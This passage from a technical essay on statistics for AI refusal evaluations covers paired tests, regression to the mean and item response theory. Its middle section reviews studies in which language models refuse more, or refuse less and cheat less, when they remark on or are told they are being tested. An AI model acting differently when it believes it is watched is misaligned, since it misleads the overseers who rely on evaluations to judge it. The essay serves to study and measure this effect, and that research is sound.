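where $b$ and $c$ count the pairs that changed in each direction. One of their examples follows 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before and after a course of treatment. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one, so $z = 10/\sqrt{22} = 2.13$. The other 139 don't appear in the formula. Adding 1,000 patients who stayed the same would leave $z$ at 2.13, but the rise in the response rate would shrink from 6.2 points to 0.9.

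A version of the test that uses all the pairs gives almost the same p-value for these patients (0.034, against 0.033 for the formula above). The choice among versions that use only the changed pairs can matter more. The traditional exact version gives 0.053, just missing significance, and Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious. Its false-positive rate should have been near 5% but was below 3% in 88% of the 9,595 scenarios they checked. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. With 16 changed prompts, as in the earlier comparison of similar models, a split of 12 to 4 is significant under the mid-p version, while the exact version requires 13 to 3.

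With several rollouts per prompt, an evaluator can't treat every pair of rollouts as a separate case. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* faced the same problem with interviews in which each patient and relative answered several questions, and used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. With equal numbers of rollouts in both conditions, that test comes down to

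$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

A constant prompt adds zero to both sums, so the result is the same for the 400 prompts and the 40. In the example, both sums equal 4, so $\chi^2$ is 4 and its square root, the z-score, is 2.0.

Conditional logistic regression extends the idea to models with several explanatory variables. It gives each prompt its own baseline and estimates one odds ratio for the change, which is the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of refusal. For each prompt, the method takes the total number of refusals across both conditions as given and uses only how they divide between the two. If a prompt has 12 refusals in 20 rollouts, they could divide in many ways, and a 9–3 split is evidence of an effect. A prompt refused in all 20 rollouts gives no information about the odds ratio, because its refusals can divide only one way. McNemar's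 test is a special case, which *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* describes as the score test of an odds ratio of 1 in this model.

These methods show that constant prompts are unnecessary for testing whether an effect exists, but not that the average over the remaining prompts correctly measures its size. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, examines this with data on whether democracies have better-educated leaders. Countries in which no leader had a graduate degree accounted for 190 of the 1,146 observations. A linear regression on all the data estimated the effect of democracy at 26.0 percentage points, and dropping those countries raised the estimate to 29.5. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error rose only from 6.0 to 6.4.

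Either figure can be right, depending on what one assumes about the constant countries. If democracy had no effect there, the average should include their zeros. But a larger push might have changed the outcome, in which case the zeros understate the effect. Beck considers these assumptions untestable and urges researchers to report both results.

Evaluators have an advantage over political scientists here because they can rerun a prompt as often as they like. In the 400-prompt example, the constant prompts produced 7,200 rollouts without one exception, so the average chance of an exception is below about 0.04%. An odds ratio of 1.5, which would move a prompt from 50% to 60%, would change a probability that small by less than 0.02 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore safely treat the effect on those prompts as zero, provided they ran them under both conditions.

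### Where the extra power comes from

Analysing fewer prompts adds almost no power, but the power can increase substantially if those prompts are run more often. The gain can be estimated with the variance formula that Miller uses for paired comparisons. The 40 changes have a variance of $0.30^2 = 0.09$. Suppose 0.04 of this comes from real differences in how the prompts respond to the change, and the remaining 0.05 or so is decoding noise, which is about the most that ten rollouts per condition can produce. With 100 rollouts per condition, the noise falls to 0.005, the total variance to 0.045 and the standard error to 3.4 points.

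| Prompts run | Rollouts per condition | Total rollouts | Effect (points) | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 10 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 40 variable | 10 | 800 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 40 variable | 50 | 4,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 40 variable | 100 | 8,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The last row assumes the evaluator already knows which 40 prompts vary. Finding them with ten rollouts of every prompt would use 4,000 of the 8,000 rollouts, so the third row is a fairer estimate of what the filter can achieve. No number of rollouts would raise the score above 3.2, because the 40 prompts would still respond differently from one another.

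If good prompts are easy to get, the evaluator can do about as well without a filter. Running 4,000 prompts once per condition also takes 8,000 rollouts and gives a z-score of about 2.7. The filter is more useful when prompts are scarce, and even more useful when the evaluator cares only about these particular prompts. In that case, true variation between the prompts is no longer a source of error, and going from 10 to 100 rollouts per condition raises the z-score from 2.8 to 8.9.

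### A different quantity

Analysing only prompts with variable outcomes changes the estimand, the quantity a study is designed to estimate. For the full set, the estimand is the average effect on harmful requests, or whatever the prompts represent. Filtering narrows it to the average effect on prompts that this model, with these settings and this judge, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

Analysing only prompts with variable outcomes makes results hard to compare between models. Suppose a new system prompt raises one model's refusal rate by 10 points on the 10% of prompts that vary for that model, and another's by 5 points on the 30% that vary for it. The increase on variable prompts is twice as large for the first model, but the increase over the full set is larger for the second, at 1.5 points compared with 1.0. The two subsets may also contain different kinds of requests.

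In Larsen's data, the size of the subset depends on the judge and the threshold. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of prompts fell below the 80% threshold for stability, compared with 10.4% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. With Claude as judge, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% agreement increased the unstable share from 6.2% to 17.6%. Copyright requests, which were unstable far more often than any other kind, would be heavily overrepresented in any of these subsets, so an evaluator could end up measuring mainly how a change affects responses to requests for song lyrics and book passages.

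Selecting prompts by some other feature also changes the estimand. For example, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied refusals on the 55 prompts in a safety set that most often led a model to mention being tested.

### More rollouts make more prompts variable

A prompt counts as variable once the model has both answered and refused it, so the subset grows with the number of rollouts. If a model answers a prompt 2% of the time and refuses it otherwise, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 18% in 10 rollouts and 87% in 100.

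The number of rollouts used to screen prompts affects the measured effect even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that, of 400 prompts, 40 are refused half the time, 100 give their less common outcome 2% of the time, and 260 never vary. A change raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on the first 40 prompts and does nothing to the rest, so the average effect across all 400 is 1 point. An evaluator who screens with 10 rollouts per prompt, keeping only prompts with variable outcomes, will keep about 58 prompts and find an average effect of 6.9 points. With 100 rollouts, the evaluator will keep about 127 prompts and find an average effect of 3.1 points.

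With enough rollouts, the subset of variable prompts may grow to include nearly every prompt. Plain sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so a refusal probability is rarely exactly 0 or 1. Angell and colleagues found that even a model whose greedy responses are almost never harmful may give a harmful response to most requests within 10,000 rollouts. Whether a prompt counts as variable therefore depends on both the prompt and the number of rollouts, so results for variable prompts are hard to interpret if the report omits that number.

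Judge errors also cause some constant prompts to be included. If a judge mislabels a random 2% of responses, 18% of the prompts that the model always refuses will show both labels in 10 rollouts. In the 400-prompt example, about 66 of the 360 constant prompts would join the 40 variable ones. An error rate of that size is realistic. In Larsen's study, the judge gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses, which is what a random error rate of just under 2% would produce. When Larsen counted only responses that both judges had labelled alike, the flip rate for two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop doesn't measure judge noise alone, because judges are most likely to disagree on borderline responses.

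### Prompts that move only after the change

Evaluators sometimes screen prompts using only baseline rollouts, because this takes less sampling and the baseline data often exist already. This screening misses any prompt that is constant at baseline but changes under the new condition. Suppose the system prompt in the main example also makes the model answer 4 of the 360 constant prompts, and that the model refused those 4 in every baseline rollout. Those 4 prompts lower the full-set refusal rate by 1 point, which cancels the 1-point rise from the 40 variable prompts, but the subset still shows a 10-point rise.

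Four prompts that switch from certain refusal to certain compliance could be the most important result of a safety evaluation. A filter that requires variation within each condition would drop them, even if the evaluator had run every prompt in both conditions, because the model refuses all ten times in one and answers all ten times in the other. McNemar's test and conditional logistic regression both keep such prompts, and justify dropping a prompt only if it has the same outcome in every run of both conditions.

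### Choosing and measuring with the same rollouts

The most damaging mistake is to use the same rollouts to select prompts and to measure their baseline refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses each of 400 prompts with 90% probability, and the evaluator keeps those with at most 8 refusals in 10 rollouts. About 106 prompts will qualify by chance. Their baseline refusal rate will be about 77%, because the rule selects prompts that happened to get unusually few refusals. On a rerun, the refusal rate for the same prompts will return to about 90%.

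If the evaluator had introduced a new system prompt before the rerun, the new prompt would seem to have raised refusals by 13 points, about 12 standard errors from zero, even though it had no effect. The milder rule of keeping any prompt with both outcomes also creates a false rise, of 5 points from a baseline of 85%.

This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents are on average shorter than their parents. It warns that without a comparison group, regression to the mean is easily mistaken for the effect of a program. In medicine, the rule for admitting patients to a study often causes the problem. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* gives the example of a trial that admits only patients whose symptom score exceeds a threshold. Many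 of them are having an unusually bad week and would improve without treatment.

*Regressive research* describes an extreme case from psychology. Researchers who study unconscious perception often analyse only the participants who seem unaware of a stimulus. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be a random selection of participants, and its performance would look like evidence of unconscious perception. The same thing happens in the example where every prompt has a refusal probability of 90%, because the prompts don't differ and only chance determines which ones pass the filter.

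In safety work, this error will make a change that does nothing look like an improvement on both harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, where most refusal probabilities are high, the filter keeps prompts that by chance were answered more often than expected, so refusals rise on the rerun. Most refusal probabilities are low on harmless prompts, so the filter keeps those that were refused unusually often, and refusals fall when they are rerun.

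Pooling the two conditions before filtering removes this bias. If the change has no effect and the evaluator drops only prompts whose 20 combined rollouts are all refusals or all answers, an unusual response is equally likely to have come from either condition. The average difference is therefore still zero. The size of the effect measured on the remaining prompts still depends on the number of rollouts.

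### Filters that keep only consistent prompts

Some researchers discard the variable prompts instead. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used both kinds of filter for different purposes. They studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each prompt, they sampled five reasoning traces and five answers from each trace. A judge model scored all 25 answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

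To find where in the reasoning a refusal takes shape, they kept prompts whose scores varied a lot overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all between answers that shared a trace (an average standard deviation of at most 0.03). With five traces and scores near 0 or 1, this means the traces split 3–2 between those that lead to refusal and those that lead to compliance. They set the thresholds so that at least 32 prompts would qualify for each model.

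For another experiment, they compared the model's internal activity during refusal and compliance, so they needed clear examples of each. They counted a prompt as a refusal if at least 80% of its scores were below 0.2, and as compliance if at least 80% were above 0.8. They discarded the rest because borderline prompts would have made the comparison less clear. Both filters suit their purposes, since neither experiment was meant to estimate how often the models refuse.

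A set of consistent prompts would be a poor choice for detecting small changes in a refusal rate. In the 400-prompt example, it would contain the 360 prompts whose refusal rates didn't change and none of the 40 whose rates did, so the measured effect would be zero. It would still detect a change strong enough to overturn firm refusals.

Regression to the mean also affects this filter, because some prompts look consistent by luck. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* uses the term "squeeze effect" for the tendency of very high or low scores to be more moderate on a repeat. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time and 25 responses are independent, the prompt has a 19% chance of counting as consistent under an 80% rule. But responses that share a reasoning trace aren't independent. If the trace fully determines the outcome, the 25 responses carry only as much information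 as five independent ones, and the chance rises to 53%. Evaluators who rerun a set of "always refused" prompts should therefore expect the model to answer some of them, even if nothing has changed.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable way to guard against regression to the mean is to choose the prompts with one set of rollouts and measure both conditions with another. The evaluator then has to leave the screening rollouts out of the baseline. In the main example, they would use half the budget and lower the z-score from 3.0 to 2.8. For trials of pain treatments, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests taking several measurements before treatment or giving every patient both the treatment and the control. The second is much easier with a language model, since one rollout doesn't affect the next.

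Fresh rollouts don't help with prompts that change only under the new condition, so the evaluator also has to run the apparently constant prompts under that condition. In the example, one rollout of each would take 360 rollouts and reveal all four prompts that had switched to always complying. Spending the same 360 rollouts on a random quarter of the prompts, four times each, would miss all four nearly a third of the time. If the model had always refused the 360 prompts and refuses every one again in these single rollouts, its average compliance rate on them is below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. The full-set refusal rate could still have dropped by up to 0.75 points, which is not much smaller than the 1-point effect under study, so a firm claim about the full set would require several rollouts of each prompt.

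With results from both groups, the evaluator can weight the subset back to the full set:

$$\bar{d} = f\,\bar{d}_v + (1-f)\,\bar{d}_c$$

Here $\bar{d}_c$ is the average change on the prompts that looked constant. If the evaluator ran every prompt in both conditions and dropped only those with the same constant outcome in both, $\bar{d}_c$ is zero and the formula reproduces the full-set estimate. With a stricter filter, $\bar{d}_c$ may not be zero. For example, a rule that drops prompts with at least 80% agreement over the 20 combined rollouts would discard a prompt that went from ten refusals to seven, a change of 30 points.

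The only drawback of fixing the selection rule in advance is less flexibility. The evaluator should write down the number of screening rollouts, the threshold, the judge, the treatment of partial answers, and whether the rule applies to the baseline or to both conditions. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to try several thresholds and report the one with the clearest result, which raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%.

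Reporting both effects also takes little extra work, and readers need the share of prompts kept to convert one into the other. In the example, an evaluator could write that refusals rose by 1.0 point over all 400 prompts (standard error 0.5) and by 10 points (standard error 4.7) on the 40 prompts (10%) whose outcomes varied in 20 rollouts. The first number measures the overall change in the model's behavior, and the second measures the change on borderline requests. A prompt whose outcome is constant for one model may still have a different outcome for another, so an evaluator who plans to compare several models should keep it in the test set.

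An evaluator can also avoid the filter by fitting a mixed model to all the prompts. Let $p_{ic}$ be the refusal probability of prompt $i$ in condition $c$, and let $x_c$ be 1 with the change and 0 without it. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}} = \alpha_i + (\beta + u_i)\,x_c$$

Each prompt has its own starting point $\alpha_i$ and its own response to the change, $\beta + u_i$. Conditional logistic regression assumes nothing about how the starting points are distributed, but a mixed model treats them as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. Constant prompts stay in the mixed model because they help to estimate the width of that distribution. To get an effect in percentage points, the evaluator calculates every prompt's predicted refusal probability with and without the change and averages the differences.

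The mixed model assumes a normal curve, which can fit refusals badly. A normal curve wide enough to put 90% of prompts at the extremes is almost flat in the middle, so it implies that about as many prompts have a minority outcome between 2% and 12% of the time as have a more even split. If nearly all of a model's prompts are either certain or close to a coin flip, as in the main example, the mixed model will predict many slightly variable prompts that don't exist. Comparing the number of variable prompts it predicts with the number in the data is a quick way to check the fit.

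## Why do studies of test awareness and refusal disagree?

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark in it that the user may be testing them. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, or test awareness. If a model refuses more often when it makes such a remark, its refusal rate in an evaluation may overstate how often it would refuse real users. Two studies from May 2026 disagree about whether these remarks increase refusals, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), from November, still cites both without resolving the disagreement. The two studies used different prompts, interventions and effect measures, and only some of the models they tested were the same.

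### The two findings

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, tested open models on about 19 benchmarks. A judge model flagged every reasoning trace in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. About 3–6% of responses were flagged, and in these the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

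One experiment tested whether a model's remarks about being tested cause refusals, using a single model, Kimi K2.5, and prompts from FORTRESS, which contains harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, who later adapted the method, the remark itself caused the change in compliance.

Even if the whole 3-to-18-point gap is causal, it can't change an average refusal rate much. If 6% of responses mention a test and this makes them 18 points more likely to be refusals, the average rises by about 1 point (0.06 × 18).

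Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested eight open models, including Kimi K2.5, on four sets of 500 prompts. One set measured safety, with responses scored for harm from 0 to 4, and the others covered misaligned choices, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They made three comparisons:

- They ran each prompt ten times and compared the responses that mentioned a test with those that didn't.
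- They inserted a remark about testing into traces that had none. As a control, they inserted a remark about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with tests.
- They cut traces just before the first remark about testing and resampled until the model finished without making another. The control traces kept the remark and were resampled from just after it.

Inserting a remark about a test a third of the way through the trace had almost no effect on any of the four sets, and removing one had only small effects. Responses that spontaneously mentioned a test differed from those that didn't by at most 3.7 points, mainly on the safety prompts.

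Knecht and colleagues summarise these shifts with Cohen's ω, which in its standard form is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(q_j - p_j)^2}{p_j}}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of answers in category $j$ without and with the remark. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. The largest values were 0.06 for inserting a remark, 0.12 for removing one and 0.31 for the natural comparison.

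The ω for a given percentage-point change depends on the starting rate. With two categories, a 3.7-point change gives an ω of 0.07 from a starting rate of 50% and 0.30 from a starting rate of 1.5%. A natural difference of a few points can therefore be a negligible change in the average and still count as a medium effect when the behavior is rare.

### Pooled rates and per-prompt rates

Zhuang and Aranguri looked at what kind of test the model mentions. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 FORTRESS prompts that had drawn the most remarks about testing, and sorted the remarks by whether they described a test of capabilities (what the model can do) or of safety (what it will agree to do). The table gives refusal rates both pooled across all responses and averaged across prompts.

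| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Responses | Pooled refusal rate | Average of per-prompt rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Safety | 3,008 | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% | 69.8% |

The gap in refusal rate between responses that mention a safety test and those that mention no test is 45 percentage points when responses are pooled across prompts, but 35 points when every prompt counts equally. Pooling gives more weight to prompts where the model often mentions a safety test, and the model may refuse those prompts more often for other reasons.

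Pooling responses from different prompts can create a gap in refusal rates between responses that mention a test and those that don't, even when the mention has no effect. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 90% of the time and mentions a test in 80% of its responses to it. It refuses another prompt 10% of the time and mentions a test in 20% of its responses. If mentioning a test doesn't affect refusal on either prompt and both prompts are sampled equally, the pooled refusal rate will still be 74% with a mention and 26% without.

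Averaging by prompt removes most of this problem, but some prompts never produced a particular kind of remark, so the groups still cover slightly different prompts. The cleanest observational comparison takes the difference between the two refusal rates within each prompt that has both kinds of response. Even then, the remark may result from reasoning that was already likely to end in refusal.

The choice also affects the error bars. Zhuang and Aranguri treat responses as independent and give the capabilities group's refusal rate a margin of ±1.8 points. A bootstrap that accounts for the small number of prompts gives a 95% interval of 45.0% to 67.2% for the same group's compliance rate, which is about six times as wide. The 2,863 responses therefore give about as precise an estimate as 75 independent ones would. The ±0.7-point margin for responses that mention no test also assumes independence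 and would widen in the same way.

Knecht and colleagues' natural comparison has a different weakness. For each prompt, it compares the majority vote among responses that mentioned a test with the majority vote among those that didn't. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, whether or not it mentions a test, and mentions a test in one of ten responses. That response has a 70% chance of being a refusal, but there is a 90% chance that most of the other nine are refusals. Mentioning a test would then seem to lower refusals by 20 points, even though it has no effect. If such mentions are rare and the model usually refuses, this bias could hide a real increase, although it disappears on prompts that the model always refuses. Comparing the share of refusals in each group would avoid the bias.

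### Inserted and spontaneous remarks

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks. For each of 52 prompts, they took one trace that didn't mention a test, cut it at a random sentence, added a remark and sampled 50 continuations. They tried 12 remarks, all beginning "Wait, the user might be testing". Six of them gave these results:

| Rest of the remark | Refusal rate | Change from the generic remark (95% interval) |
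|---|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% | −9.9 (−13.4 to −6.5) |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% | −2.8 (−5.1 to −0.6) |
| "me" (generic) | 58.7% | – |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% | +3.0 (+0.2 to +5.7) |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% | +9.8 (+5.7 to +13.9) |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% | +12.0 (+6.8 to +17.2) |

The paper's results section describes these figures as shifts in compliance, which would mean that remarks about safety made the model more willing to help. The appendix labels them refusal rates, and its worked example and the paper's discussion both fit that reading. Remarks about safety therefore raised refusals relative to the generic remark, and four of the five remarks about capabilities lowered them.

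The largest effects come from remarks that hint at an answer. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that "my ability to refuse" obviously nudges the model toward refusing. A remark about following complex instructions nudges it toward complying. The fairest comparison is between "me for capabilities" and "me for safety", which differ by 5.8 points (interval 2.5 to 9.5).

This experiment shows that the content of a remark matters, but it is less informative about whether mentioning a test matters at all. The model refused these prompts 46.3% of the time with no insertion and 58.7% of the time after the generic remark. Some of that rise could come from interrupting the model with "Wait", which might make it reconsider. Knecht and colleagues used control remarks to address this problem, but Zhuang and Aranguri included no insertion unrelated to testing.

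An experiment at OpenAI also suggests that content matters. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied AI agents that meet warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few general remarks meant to suit all four prompt sets, so they may have missed effects that depend on more specific remarks.

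Spontaneous remarks are harder to test because models tend to repeat them. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut traces just before a remark, about two thirds of the continuations contained another of the same kind, more than half of them in the next sentence, so they drew no causal conclusion from this experiment.

The published subgroups can be combined to compare all continuations from just before the remark with all those from just after it. For remarks about capabilities, the refusal rate was 45.7% without the original remark and 45.5% with it. For remarks about safety, it was 73.5% without and 74.6% with. These differences have no published intervals and come from only 44 prompts. They also understate the effect of removing every remark, since most continuations contained a new one. If remarks affect refusal only through whether the trace mentions a safety test at all, the 1.1-point difference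 for safety remarks corresponds to an effect of about 3.6 points.

The inserted remarks had more room to raise refusals because they went into traces that hadn't mentioned a test and more often led to an answer. The choice of model or prompts can't explain why the insertions had a much larger effect, because the model is the same and the 44 prompts are a subset of the 52.

Knecht and colleagues avoided the repetition by resampling up to 20 times until a trace contained no remark. This also favors continuations that differ in other ways. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, continuations that didn't return to the subject of a safety test refused 67% of the time, versus 76% for those that did. Keeping only the first kind should exaggerate the effect of removing a remark, so the small effects in Knecht and colleagues' results are more convincing. However, they often reached the limit of 20 attempts,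 so the most persistent remarks may be underrepresented.

Removing a model's remark about being tested also doesn't necessarily remove whatever led the model to make it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using a model's internal activity. Across six open models, the correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and a judge's score for remarks about being tested in the response never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than for a random direction in the activity. If a model's behavior depends on something it never writes down, experiments on its written reasoning will miss the effect.

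### Prompts with room to change

Knecht and colleagues used their safety prompts without jailbreaks, and the models rarely gave unsafe responses. Models refused Zhuang and Aranguri's prompts a little under half the time, so the same underlying effect would look much larger on these prompts.

In Zhuang and Aranguri's pooled data for 52 prompts, 63.3% of responses that mentioned any test were refusals, compared with 36.3% of the others, an odds ratio of about 3. For a hypothetical model that already refused every prompt 97% of the time, the same odds ratio would raise the refusal rate to 99%, a gain of 2 points instead of 27. ω would then be 0.12, the same as the largest value that Knecht and colleagues found for removing a remark. Their small effects on safety therefore don't rule out a strong effect on borderline requests. If the model always responds the same way to most of the prompts,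 those prompts also dilute the average, as they do in a refusal comparison.

Lack of room to change can't explain all of Knecht and colleagues' results, though. Political opinions have plenty of room to change, yet inserting a remark a third of the way through the trace had almost no effect on them (ω = 0.01). Inserting it at the very start raised noncommittal answers by 11.3 points. They take this as a sign that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. Zhuang and Aranguri cut their traces at random points, so they could check this by comparing early insertions with late ones.

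Even among prompts chosen for frequent remarks, a minority produced most of the effect. The average difference between "my ability to refuse" and "my ability to follow complex instructions" was 21.9 points. Over the 31 prompts left after removing the 21 most influential, it was 4.6 points, so those 21 account for nearly 90% of the total. Chance inflates this share because the same responses were used to rank the prompts and measure the effect, but with 50 continuations per remark, chance is unlikely to explain most of the share.

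Choosing prompts because they elicit remarks about being tested doesn't by itself create a false effect on refusals, since the selection doesn't use the refusal labels. But it does make those remarks far more common. On the 52 prompts, 37% of Qwen3-32B's responses mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues, using a stricter judge, found at least a weak sign of test awareness in only about 5% of the same model's responses to an honesty benchmark.

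If remarks caused the whole 27-point gap, eliminating them would lower the refusal rate on the selected prompts by 10 points. If remarks appeared in 5% of responses, eliminating them would lower the rate by a little over 1 point. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how common the remarks are and how much they affect refusal. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) similarly criticizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for reporting how often signs of awareness appear but giving little or no estimate of how they change the model's behavior.

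### Models that move in opposite directions

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. In Knecht and colleagues' results, Qwen3-32B accounts for most of the effect on safety, and every other model has an ω below 0.08. Zhuang and Aranguri chose Qwen3-32B, the only one of the eight models for which both studies' results would lead us to expect an effect, although they found a similar pattern for inserted remarks in a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

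The results for Kimi K2.5 are harder to explain. Aranguri and Bloom found that remarks about being tested affected its refusals on FORTRESS, but Knecht and colleagues found almost no effect on its safety scores. The model name is the same in both studies, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the prompts, how the traces were changed, or the use of harm scores instead of refusal labels.

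An average over several models can also hide large effects that point in different directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that a system prompt saying safety researchers would review the response made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Averaged together, the two effects are a fall of only 6 points. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the subset of prompts behind this comparison, so a study that looked only for such mentions would have missed both effects.

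Steering experiments, which change a model's internal activity as it writes, also give mixed results. In Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering QwQ towards test awareness raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 36% to 56%. For a Qwen3 model, steering away from awareness raised that share from 20% to 42%.

Newer models may respond differently again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This quick test measured cheating in a single environment, so it is weak evidence about refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that results for the open models of early 2026 apply to their successors.

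### What would settle it

Some of the explanations could be tested without new rollouts. Someone could relabel Knecht and colleagues' safety responses as refusals or answers, then calculate the change in refusal share for each prompt, separately for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. They could average the change over all 500 prompts, and again over only the prompts that produced both refusals and answers when the two conditions are pooled, with intervals based on prompts. A clear effect in the second group would mean that prompts the model always refused or always answered had diluted the result. If the effect were close to zero there too, with a narrow interval, dilution couldn't be the main explanation.

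Separating the other explanations requires a new experiment that runs both models on three sets of prompts: Knecht and colleagues' safety prompts, a random sample of FORTRESS, and the FORTRESS prompts that draw the most remarks. Each prompt would get the same insertions, including a remark unrelated to testing, and the same removal procedure, and one judge would label refusals in all the responses. If these changes affected Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on both FORTRESS sets but not on the plainer safety prompts, the likely cause would be the style of the requests. If they affected it only on the prompts that draw the most remarks, the likely cause would be prompt selection. An effect from insertions but not from removals would suggest that the artificial text was responsible.

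The high-awareness prompts should come from a separate set of rollouts. One way to find them is to count remarks. Aranguri proposes another, monitoring test awareness through the scores the model computes for possible next tokens.

The experiment would need more prompts than Zhuang and Aranguri had. Judging by the interval for "my ability to refuse", 52 prompts with 50 continuations each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. If other prompts varied as much in their response, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 320 prompts in each set.

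## Which prompts does item response theory say to keep?

Item response theory (IRT), the statistical theory behind many school and professional exams, includes a rule for choosing questions. Applied to language models, the rule favours prompts that separate models from one another. A prompt can do that even if each model responds to it the same way on every rollout, so IRT gives only limited support for keeping just the prompts whose outcomes vary between rollouts of the same model.

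*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) both found that a few dozen prompts or fewer, chosen with IRT, can often rank models in nearly the same order as a full benchmark. The method helps less when the evaluator wants an accurate refusal rate, and it tends to discard prompts that models almost never fail.

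### The two-parameter logistic model

IRT treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a test item. Both groups used the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. If refusing counts as passing, the chance that model $m$ refuses prompt $i$ is

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's trait, which on harmful prompts is roughly its strictness. The prompt's difficulty, $b_i$, is the strictness at which a model refuses it half the time. Difficulty is low for prompts that even lax models refuse and high for those that only strict models refuse. The prompt's discrimination, $a_i$, measures how sharply the refusal probability rises with strictness. The trait has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its mean across models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

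If a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, an average model refuses it 50% of the time, a model one standard deviation stricter 88% of the time, and a model one standard deviation laxer 12%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the stricter model would refuse it 62% of the time and the laxer one 38%, so a refusal would be much weaker evidence that a model is strict.

Software estimates all the traits, difficulties and discriminations together from a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. The 2PL assumes that a single trait explains why the results on different prompts are correlated. Once a model's trait is known, its refusal on one prompt should not help predict whether it will refuse another.

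### How much a prompt reveals

A prompt helps to estimate a model's trait if its refusal probability changes a lot with the trait, compared with the noise in one response. Under the 2PL, the probability changes at a rate of $aP(1-P)$, and the variance of one response is $P(1-P)$. Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information:

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\,P_i(1-P_i)$$

The information from different prompts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated trait is one divided by the square root of the total.

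With $a = 2$, a prompt that the model refuses half the time has an information of 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. A prompt with the same discrimination that the model refuses 98% of the time has 4 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.08. Twenty-five prompts refused half the time give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, while 25 refused 98% of the time give about 0.7. It would take about 320 prompts refused 98% of the time to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

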